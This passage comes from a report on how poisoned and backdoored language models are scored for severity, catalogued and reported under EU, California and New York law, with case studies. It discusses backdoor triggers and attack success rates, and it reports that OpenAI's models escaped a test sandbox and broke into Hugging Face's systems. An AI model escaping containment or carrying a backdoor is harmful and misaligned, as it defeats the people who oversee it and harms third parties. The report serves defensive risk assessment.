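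The 100% is an attack success rate for the planted behaviour. For anyone to exploit the result, the altered code would also have to pass the kernel's human reviewers and reach computers in use. As a rough guide,

exploitable flaws in use = changes written × share with a flaw × share of those that pass review and reach users.

Suppose a team accepts 1,000 code changes a year from a model. A clean model puts a serious flaw in 1% of them, a poisoned model puts one in 20%, and review catches 90% of the flaws in both cases. The finished software would then contain one flaw from the clean model or 20 from the poisoned one, an uplift of 19 flaws a year. If the attacker has designed the flaw to look like normal code, review may catch a smaller share of planted flaws than accidental ones, and the uplift would be larger.

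A count of flaws also leaves out what the attacker knows. Someone who wants to exploit an accidental flaw has to find it, and the owner may find and fix it before they do. The person who poisoned the model already knows what kind of flaw to look for and may have a working attack ready. Two programs with the same number of flaws can therefore carry different risks. A comparison could account for this by measuring how long an attacker takes to break into each program, if the attacker is told about the planted flaw in the poisoned case.

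Replacing the poisoned model does not repair the software it helped write. Each flaw remains until someone finds it and users install a corrected version. In the meantime, other developers may copy the code into their own programs. An organisation can find the affected code only if it knows which model generated which changes, and many development teams do not record that.

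## Scoring the severity of a poisoned model

A severity score is a number that ranks how serious a weakness is. Security teams usually know of more weaknesses than they have time to fix, and the scores help them decide what to fix first. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates weaknesses in software and hardware from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that helps computer security response teams, maintains CVSS. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

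### How CVSS 3.1 builds a score

The analyst answers eight questions about a weakness, each with a fixed list of answers. Four concern exploitability, or how easily someone can use the weakness: whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern damage to confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system running), each rated none, low or high. The remaining question, scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the weak component's security boundary.

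The answers form a string of abbreviations called a vector. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) assigns a vector to the Composite Backdoor Attack, which plants a backdoor with a multi-part trigger in a language model.

They rate the attack as one that works over a network (AV:N), is complex (AC:H), and needs no access rights (PR:N) or user action (UI:N). They also rate it as changing scope (S:C) and causing a low loss of confidentiality (C:L), a high loss of integrity (I:H) and no loss of availability (A:N).

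CVSS assigns a number to each answer. A low loss counts as 0.22 and a high one as 0.56. The formula, which the US standards agency also publishes in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, first combines the three losses and converts the result into an impact:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

Exploitability multiplies the numbers for network access (0.85), high complexity (0.44), no access rights (0.85) and no user action (0.85):

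exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

When the scope changes, the score is 1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22), which rounds up to 7.5, or High. The analyst rates complexity as either high or low. Changing only that rating from high to low replaces 0.44 with 0.77, which raises exploitability to 3.89 and the score to 9.3, or Critical.

The formula's constants reflect expert judgement rather than measurements. FIRST explains that its experts sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups. They accepted errors of about half a point, so a weakness that the experts would call High can score as much as 9.3. NIST (2022) also used the maintainers' expert opinion as the standard when it evaluated the formula. Experts would therefore probably rank a weakness that scores 8 above one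 that scores 4, but the first doesn't necessarily cause twice the damage.

Availability means something different in CVSS than in poisoning research, where an availability attack lowers a model's accuracy. Under CVSS, a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers has lost integrity.

### Scores for eight poisoning attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. They used four scoring systems, including CVSS 3.1 and DREAD. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The researchers got proposed ratings from three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity), checked the reasoning, questioned the AI systems when an answer looked wrong, and averaged the results.

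| Attack | CVSS 3.1 score | DREAD score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of backdoor attacks | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.8 |
| Backdoor in a code-completion model | 8.5 (High) | 7.6 |
| Trigger hidden in prompt text | 7.5 (High) | 7.6 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 7.5 (High) | 7.0 |
| Tampering with a model's internal activity | 7.5 (High) | 7.6 |
| Tampering with a clinical model | 5.9 (Medium) | 7.2 |
| Malicious documents that a model retrieves | 5.9 (Medium) | 5.8 |
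| Poisoned human preference data | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.6 |

The attacks through prompt text and retrieved documents leave the training data and weights alone, so they are not poisoning in the strict sense.

The CVSS scores span four points because the attacks differ in scope and in how easy they are to carry out. All eight vectors have the same damage ratings: low for confidentiality, high for integrity and none for availability. Tampering with a clinical model is rated Medium, although its DREAD damage rating of 9 is the highest of the eight. The top CVSS score went to a benchmark, which is a collection of attacks for research rather than a single attack.

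Three jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) received the same vector as the Composite Backdoor Attack. The vector has no place to record that a backdoor remains in the model for anyone who knows the trigger, while a jailbreak affects the conversation in which someone uses it.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, mainly because the ratings vary too little to tell attacks apart. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks have the attack vector rating "network". The average DREAD scores of the seven kinds of attack all lie between 6.8 and 7.2. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future scoring systems include attack success rates, details of the model and its data, and harms such as misinformation.

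Low variation alone is weak evidence, since attacks of the same kind may be about equally serious. Showing that a scale ranks attacks wrongly requires an independent measure of harm, which the study didn't have. The study's ratings are also unstable. For one jailbreak, the three AI systems' answers gave CVSS scores of 8.7, 7.4 and 5.9. One system rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the other two as none, so the average rating was low, which none of them had chosen. To test the method, the researchers had the AI systems score nine known software flaws, and seven of the CVSS vectors matched the published ones. But those flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the AI systems may have seen the published scores in training.

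Mansour Bahar and Wazan also write that poisoning leaves confidentiality unchanged, but all eight of their vectors include a low confidentiality loss. Without that loss, the worked example would score 6.8, which is Medium.

DREAD can understate the severity of poisoning because it gives a lower discoverability rating to weaknesses that are hard to find, since fewer attackers could use them. Whoever planted a backdoor already knows about it, so its obscurity mainly hinders the defender. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe the eight attacks as particularly dangerous because they are hard to detect, yet the attacks received discoverability ratings of only 4 to 6, which lowered their totals.

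### CVSS 4.0 and OWASP's system for agents

CVSS 4.0, the current version, replaces the question about scope with separate ratings for the system the attacker compromises and for other systems harmed as a result, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. This suits poisoned agents. If a backdoor makes an agent copy a customer database, for example, an analyst can rate the damage to the agent and to the database separately. Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, but these add information without changing the score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

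OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. It was at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion. AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the gap between that score and 10:

addition = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + addition) × mitigation factor

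The ten factors describe the agent, including how freely it acts, which tools it controls and how long it keeps memories. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier runs from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one that criminals already use. The mitigation factor is 1 when defences are weak or absent and 0.67 when they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false information in the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks company data. The employee tampers with a retrieval source rather than the model, but the arithmetic would be the same for a poisoned model. The CVSS score is 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The addition to the CVSS score is therefore 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, which gives a final score of 8.9 with no mitigation. Strong defences would lower it to 5.9.

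Some of the ratings in this example are debatable. OWASP gives the agent the full mark for self-modification because it draws on the poisoned database, but OWASP's own definition reserves that mark for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. With a zero instead, the score would be 8.4. OWASP set the 0.67 by consensus and intends to revise it as organisations report data. It also warns that the scores only give an order, so users should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent.

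The formula also compresses scores near the top of the scale. In OWASP's first eight worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 8.9 and 10.0. Mansour Bahar and Wazan criticised older systems for the same lack of spread.

### Why these scores fit poisoning badly

CVSS has no metric for attack success rate. Attack complexity comes closest, since FIRST reserves the low rating for attacks with "repeatable success", but its only values are low and high. In the agent experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, 80 poisoned traces almost never produced leaks and 100 almost always did. An analyst could express that difference by rating complexity high for 80 traces and low for 100. But two backdoors that work 30% and 80% of the time might well get the same score.

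The base score also does not account for changes in a weakness over time. Further clean training almost erased one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, while the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived such training. The two backdoors could have identical vectors, even though the first might be gone before the model reached users.

CVSS also leaves out uplift, the increase in a later attack's success caused by the poisoning. FIRST tells analysts to rate the outcome most directly associated with an attack and, if the attack makes an existing loss worse, to rate the final level of loss rather than the increase. In *Truth Serum*, poisoning raised the success rate of membership inference from 7% to 59%. A CVSS rating based on the final level would be the same if membership inference had already succeeded 50% of the time on the clean model.

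Developers can usually fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and releasing a patch. A poisoned model has no faulty lines to correct, so its owner may have to retrain or replace it, or try to remove a backdoor without being able to check that the removal worked. Some poisoned models are easy to fix, since someone who downloaded a tampered copy can replace it with the original. CVSS scores barely distinguish these from the hard cases. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment that multiplies the score by 0.95 if there is an official fix and by 1 if there is none, so an official fix would lower the worked example only from 7.5 to 7.2. Version 4.0 dropped this adjustment.

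If the severity of a poisoned model depends on success rate, persistence, uplift and difficulty of repair, a score that leaves these out can easily rank models in the wrong order.

### The case for a common scale

These omissions matter most when people treat a CVSS score as a complete measure of risk, and FIRST does not claim that it is one. The specification also leaves out the number of customers affected, financial losses and threats to life, and FIRST suggests that organisations weigh such factors separately. A team can also weigh a backdoor's success rate and persistence separately.

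The team also has to compare the poisoned model with its other problems, such as a flaw in its email server. A scale designed only for poisoning could rank poisoned models but would not help the team choose between the model and the server. OWASP warns, for example, that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS base scores. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the vector with it, so others can check each judgement. In the worked example, the vector lets readers see that the 7.5 depends on a doubtful rating for confidentiality.

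CVSS 3.1 also lets organisations adapt a published score to their own circumstances by stating how much they depend on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The worked example rises from 7.5 to 9.0 for a hospital where a loss of integrity could be catastrophic, and falls to 5.8 for a company where it would do only limited harm. The same hospital adjustment raises the score for the attack on a clinical model from 5.9 to 7.3, which is High. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* also describes the published base score as a reasonable worst case that users should refine for their own deployment.

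CVSS is a workable way to decide how urgently to deal with a poisoned model compared with other security problems, but it ranks poisoned models poorly against one another unless the analyst also reports the measured attack success rate, how long the backdoor survives further training, and how much, if at all, the poisoning helps later attacks.

### Putting measured success into the score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks the attacks that a particular attacker, such as a customer or an employee, could make on a particular AI system. Its score includes measured success rates.

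The system's owner first fills in a questionnaire, and FRAME converts the answers to numbers from 0 to 1. The questions cover feasibility, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data, and impact, such as how serious wrong outputs would be. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the relevant feasibility answers together. It then takes the logarithm of the product and rescales it so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

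The success rate comes from a database of published experiments. If no experiment matches the system exactly, FRAME averages the results of similar ones and gives closer matches more weight. It then calculates:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

FRAME calculates the likelihood separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as altering a road sign, then combines the two into the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula includes the success rate, which CVSS omits, but it has no term for persistence or uplift.

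The published formula for impact appears to be wrong. It multiplies the values of (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so the result falls as the harm gets worse, although Shapira and colleagues write that it should rise. They probably meant 1 minus that product. For two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the published formula gives an impact of 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9. If the attack is purely digital, with a feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.9, its risk score is 0.5 by the published formula and 4.9 by the corrected one.

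Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. Developers and researchers who knew each system agreed that the five attacks FRAME ranked highest for it were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning rated FRAME's overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. However, both groups saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had first ranked the attacks themselves. In the paper's most detailed case, a model that scores product reviews, none of the top five attacks involved poisoning, so the experts' approval of that list is little evidence that FRAME ranks poisoning correctly.

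Many of FRAME's inputs are judgements. The owner estimates feasibility and harm, an expert helped decide which conditions and harms apply to each attack, and the researchers chose the weights for inexact matches. The success rates are measurements, but GPT-4o extracted them from research papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 on the 50 records the researchers checked by hand. With poisoning, the success rate also depends heavily on how much poison the attacker adds. Averaging one experiment with 80 poisoned traces and another with 100 could give a rate of about 49%, which would not describe either experiment.

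Feasibility is rescaled so that the easiest attack on any system gets a 1, whether the system is well defended or unprotected. The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system, but they can't show which of two systems is in more danger. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an organisation with several models could merge the models' lists into one, ordered by severity.

Their method for updating a score after the owner adds a defence also needs correcting. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against the defended model, but the old score already includes a success rate. If an attack succeeded half the time both before and after the change, the defence would have had no effect, yet the risk score would halve. An owner who has tried to remove a backdoor can rescore the model correctly by replacing the old success rate with the new one and recalculating.

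## Reporting poisoning: databases, laws and unclear cases

An organisation that finds a poisoned model may have to report it, and whom it should tell depends on whether it is reporting a weakness, an attack or a harm. If a program for loading models runs any code hidden in a model file, that flaw is a weakness, even if nobody ever exploits it. Someone who uses the flaw to alter the weights of a hospital's model has carried out an attack. If the altered model then recommends a dangerous dose and a patient takes it, the patient suffers a harm. Most legal duties to report start when a harm occurs, so a company can know about a backdoor that nobody has triggered and have no duty to report it.

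### Where each report goes

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of flaws in particular products, run by the non-profit MITRE with US government funding. Software makers and other authorised organisations give each flaw its own number, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same one.

The flaw in the model-loading program would fit the CVE system easily. A poisoned model fits less well, because the fault is in one set of weights and not in code that customers can patch. In 2024, however, the software company Red Hat assigned the number CVE-2024-3094 to a backdoor that someone had inserted into xz Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. A developer that had released a backdoored version of a popular model could cite this precedent to ask for a number. If a bank had trained a poisoned model for its own use, a CVE record would help nobody,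 since no one else runs the model.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is the place to report an attack. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's goals, which it calls tactics. Each ATLAS case study breaks one attack into steps and links each step to a technique in the catalogue. The case studies include both crimes and demonstrations by researchers. The catalogue held 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

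Two public collections record harms from AI. The AI Incident Database gathers news articles and other reports about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to accept it. They file potential harms separately, as "issues". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects events automatically from news coverage. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the OECD defines an "AI incident" as an event that results in actual harm and an "AI hazard" as one that is only potentially harmful. A dormant backdoor is therefore a hazard, and the monitor would pick it up only if journalists wrote about it.

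### What the ATLAS labels mean

Since September 2025, ATLAS has given each technique a maturity label, which shows how strong the evidence is that attackers can use it or have done so. Feasible means the technique has worked in research. Demonstrated means it has worked on a realistic system, either in a demonstration or in an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels, according to Cunningham (2026), who works at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

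The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels eroding a model's integrity as Realized, meaning that real attackers have made a model behave worse. This technique belongs to the Impact tactic, which covers manipulating, disrupting or destroying AI systems and data, or eroding confidence in them. The same edition labels inserting a backdoor trigger as only Demonstrated, meaning that the known cases come from people testing or demonstrating the method.

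The difference between the labels could mean that criminals do not plant backdoors, or that they plant them and nobody finds out. A model that has visibly gone wrong attracts attention, whereas a good backdoor goes unnoticed until someone uses it, and perhaps afterwards too. The public record would therefore contain more cases of eroded integrity even if both attacks were equally common.

Other entries confirm that the labels reflect documented evidence, not how hard a technique is. Searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target is only Feasible, while searching repositories of unpublished papers is Demonstrated, although any attacker who can do one can do the other. A label also does not carry over from a broad technique to a narrower one. Acquiring public AI artifacts is Realized, but acquiring datasets, one form of it, is Demonstrated. A single incident is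 enough for the highest label, however old the incident or the model. A security team that prepared only for Realized techniques would leave out backdoor triggers, although the experiments described earlier show that these triggers work reliably.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. The Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" results in "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"; "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; a breach of legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental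 rights"; or "serious harm to property or the environment".

A dormant backdoor has led to none of the four outcomes, so Article 73 would not require a report. The Commission's draft guidance lists "significant drops in accuracy" and misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but a provider has to report them only if they cause one of those outcomes.

The duty to report is fairly broad once a poisoned model causes serious harm. It covers indirect harm, and the draft guidance gives the example of a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The duty applies whatever caused the malfunction, so the provider does not have to know that anyone tampered with the model. An attack on one subgroup could also be reportable even if it injures no one. The European Commission treats a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods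 as a breach of fundamental rights, although it would limit reports to large-scale and significant interference with those rights.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that affects people across several EU countries. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

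The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training datasets as an example of a change to consider. The rule matters particularly for poisoning because the obvious response, deleting the suspect data and retraining the model, could destroy the only evidence of what happened.

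In some sectors, other EU rules replace part of this reporting duty. If the AI system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the provider reports injuries under the medical device rules instead. Operators of power grids, water supplies and similar services report under the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law. NIS2 may come closest to covering a dormant backdoor, because it includes incidents "capable of causing severe operational disruption". An operator would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. However, a lawyer could argue that an unused backdoor is not yet an "incident", which NIS2 defines as an event that compromises data or services.

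It is unclear when Article 73 takes effect. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with the main requirements for those systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the reporting duty is already in force but has nothing to apply to, because the rules that would make any system high-risk are not yet in force.

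Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reaches the same practical result in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty itself. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gives August 2026, but it predates the amendment.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable and sets a five-day limit for reporting them. If an intruder broke in and planted a backdoor in the weights, the break-in could be reportable before the backdoor had harmed anyone. Poisoning a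 few hundred web pages would be harder to describe as a breach of the provider's security.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

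- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident;
- "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

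A dormant backdoor has injured nobody, so only the last of these could cover it. If a trigger made a model switch off its developer's monitoring software in ordinary use, and the developer noticed, the developer might have to report it. But the law excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion would probably apply to a developer who found the backdoor by testing suspected triggers, and deliberate testing is one of the few ways to find a backdoor before an attacker uses it. A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

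The law may also miss some poisoning that injures people. An intruder who edits the weights has clearly modified them without permission, but poisoned training data changes the weights through a training run that the developer authorised. If a patient died because of false medical articles in the data, it is unclear whether the first item on the list would apply, and a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

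The computing threshold excludes most of the models in published poisoning experiments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters and used about 260 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about one five-thousandth of the threshold. A hospital that fine-tuned a frontier model would probably not be a frontier developer either, since the definition depends on how much computing power the organisation itself uses. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but does not require them to.

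New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same four-part definition as California's law, so it treats a dormant backdoor the same way. Developers have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later violation. The shorter deadline will not help much with poisoning if it takes months to connect an injury to the weights.

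| Law | In force | Deadline | Must the developer report a dormant backdoor? | And one that has seriously injured someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | No | Yes, if the system is high-risk and no sector rule applies instead |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Without undue delay | Possibly, if it came from a serious security breach | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models |
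| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Only in rare cases | Yes if an intruder changed a frontier model's weights, unclear if the poison was in the training data |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Only in rare cases | Same as California |

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic. The incident was not poisoning, but if the law does not cover a real break-in at another company, it is even less likely to cover a backdoor that has not yet done anything.

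California's SB 53 may change. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Tay, ByteDance, DuckDuckGo and Miasma

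People have described many kinds of real events as poisoning, but the public evidence often does not show whether anyone changed a model. Four cases illustrate this.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It withdrew the bot within about a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. The event is a case study of poisoning in ATLAS and among the earliest entries in the AI Incident Database.

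In its apology for Tay, Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability or show how far users' messages had changed the model. Some of the offensive posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which required no learning. The attack and the harm are well documented, but the share of posts caused by poisoning is unknown. Tay supports the Realized label for eroded integrity, but it provides no evidence about backdoors because nobody reported a trigger.

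In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said that its commercial models were unaffected, and that rumours that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

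ByteDance did not publish an accuracy drop, an altered model or a technical account that outsiders could check. Poisoning means tampering so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. If the interference only made training runs crash or waste time, it was sabotage but not poisoning. On the public evidence, the case is best described as an alleged attack on model training that allegedly wasted time and computing power. Even if the project had been in Europe, the EU's AI Act would not have required a report, because it exempts research and development on models not yet on the market.

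In the DuckDuckGo case, false claims that people had planted on Reddit appeared in the search engine's AI-written summaries in 2026. It is unclear whether anyone had retrained a model on the posts. A search assistant usually finds relevant pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to summarise. If that happened here, the model may have accurately summarised a false page without any change to its weights.

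Someone with access to the system could test whether the model learned the false claim in training or took it from search results. They could ask the model the same question with search switched off, then repeat the test on a version from before the posts appeared. If only the newer version makes the false claim without searching, it probably learned the claim in training. If neither does, the claim came from the search results, and removing the posts should remove it from the summaries. Until someone reports such a test, this is a case of manipulated search results and only possibly of poisoning. The classification could also change later, because developers often train on public discussions and a future model's training data could include the same posts.

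The Miasma worm of June 2026 is the easiest of the four to classify. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Miasma targeted coding tools and altered no model, so it was an attack on software and should not be counted as a poisoned model. Any flaws it exploited could receive CVE records in the usual way.

A worm of this kind could still lead to poisoning, because developers' computers sometimes hold datasets, weights and training code, which an intruder able to change files there could alter. Reports on Miasma describe no such changes. An organisation that finds this kind of worm should still compare its models and data with copies from before the infection. If investigators find poisoning in a later attack, they should record it and the infection as separate events.

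### Why counts of incidents mislead

A count of published poisoning cases depends on how many attacks happen and on how many people discover, recognise and disclose:

published cases = poisoned models × share discovered × share recognised as poisoning × share disclosed + events wrongly called poisoning

Suppose that attackers poison 100 models in a year. The owners discover a problem in 20 of them, trace it to poisoning in 10 and disclose three. Journalists also wrongly describe five other events as poisoning, such as manipulated search results. The public total is then eight, which includes only three of the 100 poisoned models. If better scanners doubled the share discovered the next year, the total would rise to 11 even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

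Probably only a small share of poisoning is discovered, because backdoors rarely show up in ordinary tests. Even visible harm may go unnoticed for months, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate for health care. Owners who notice that a model has become less accurate may blame a change in their data, retrain the model and never learn the cause.

Few owners then have a reason to disclose what they found. Companies can report to California or New York confidentially because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. A summary that combines weight tampering with loss of control and other incidents may not show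 whether any of them involved poisoning.

The databases also count different things. One poisoned open-weight model used in 500 products might produce one CVE record, one ATLAS case study and hundreds of harms, or no entries at all. The OECD's monitor depends on news coverage, so it is more likely to include an embarrassing chatbot than a tampered model inside a factory. An increase in ATLAS case studies may only mean that researchers have demonstrated more attacks. Adding the totals would count some events several times and still leave out those that no database recorded.

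None of these databases records how many models anyone has checked, so their incident counts can prove that an attack has happened but can't show how common poisoning is. Ten backdoors found among 50 suspicious models would give the same count as ten found among a million randomly chosen ones, but imply a very different risk. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to scan a random sample of models in use and correct for the backdoors their scanner misses.

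### What a useful report would contain

California's reporting form, which New York's law copies, has to cover four things: the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An agency could learn from this that something had gone wrong, but not necessarily whether the model was poisoned or who else was at risk. A more useful report would contain:

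- the exact model and version, with a digital fingerprint of the weights so that others can check whether they have the same copy;
- what the attacker changed (training data, weights, training code or only a source that the model searches) and the evidence for it;
- when the tampering happened, when someone discovered it and how;
- the amount of poison, if known, and whether the harmful behaviour needs a trigger;
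- clean accuracy and attack success rate, with the number of tests and the same measurements for a clean version;
- any later attack that the poisoning made easier, and the uplift;
- who relied on the model, what harm they suffered and how strong the link to the poisoning is;
- other models and products that use the same data or weights;
- what the owner has done to repair the model, and the attack success rate afterwards;
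- which statements are measurements, which are inferences and which are allegations.

The last item would have helped with most of the unclear cases. For example, a report on the DuckDuckGo summaries could have listed the false output as observed and retraining as unknown. A database could then have filed the report without calling the case poisoning.

Publishing the trigger would let anyone activate the backdoor in copies still in use. The owner could send the trigger to the authorities and known users of the model first, and publish it once those users have had time to replace their copies. The owner should publish the fingerprint immediately, because people can use it to identify the poisoned model but not to attack it.

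## Including poisoning in an impact assessment

An organisation deciding whether to use a model has to consider poisoning before there is any incident to report or known weakness to score. It can do so in an impact assessment, a documented study of how an AI system could affect people, which it completes before deployment and updates during use.

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, which ISO and IEC published in May 2025. It is guidance for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. An assessor who follows it describes the system, its data, its model and where people will use it, then lists the people it could affect, the likely benefits and harms, and what the organisation will do about the harms. The final draft of January 2025 lets each organisation decide when to make an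 assessment, but recommends considering a new one when the data, the system's performance, its users or the law changes.

To cover poisoning, the assessor has to work out what would happen to people if the model gave wrong answers, and how someone could cause those answers. Hospital managers may be able to answer the first question but know little about training data, while a software supplier may have the opposite problem. Most of the frameworks also treat the two questions separately.

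### Harm and tampering in the main frameworks

ISO/IEC 42005 has a heading for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the final draft limits to the predictable behaviour of a system's intended users. Someone who plants false articles in a training set is not an intended user, so poisoning doesn't count as this kind of misuse. It fits better as a system failure, which the standard covers under the same heading, and the assessor can record where the data and model came from under other headings. But none of the headings is about attacks, so an assessor could fill in all of them without considering an attacker. A separate security standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers attacks. According to the website ISO27001security, it gives about a page of advice on each threat, including the possible consequences and ways to detect it.

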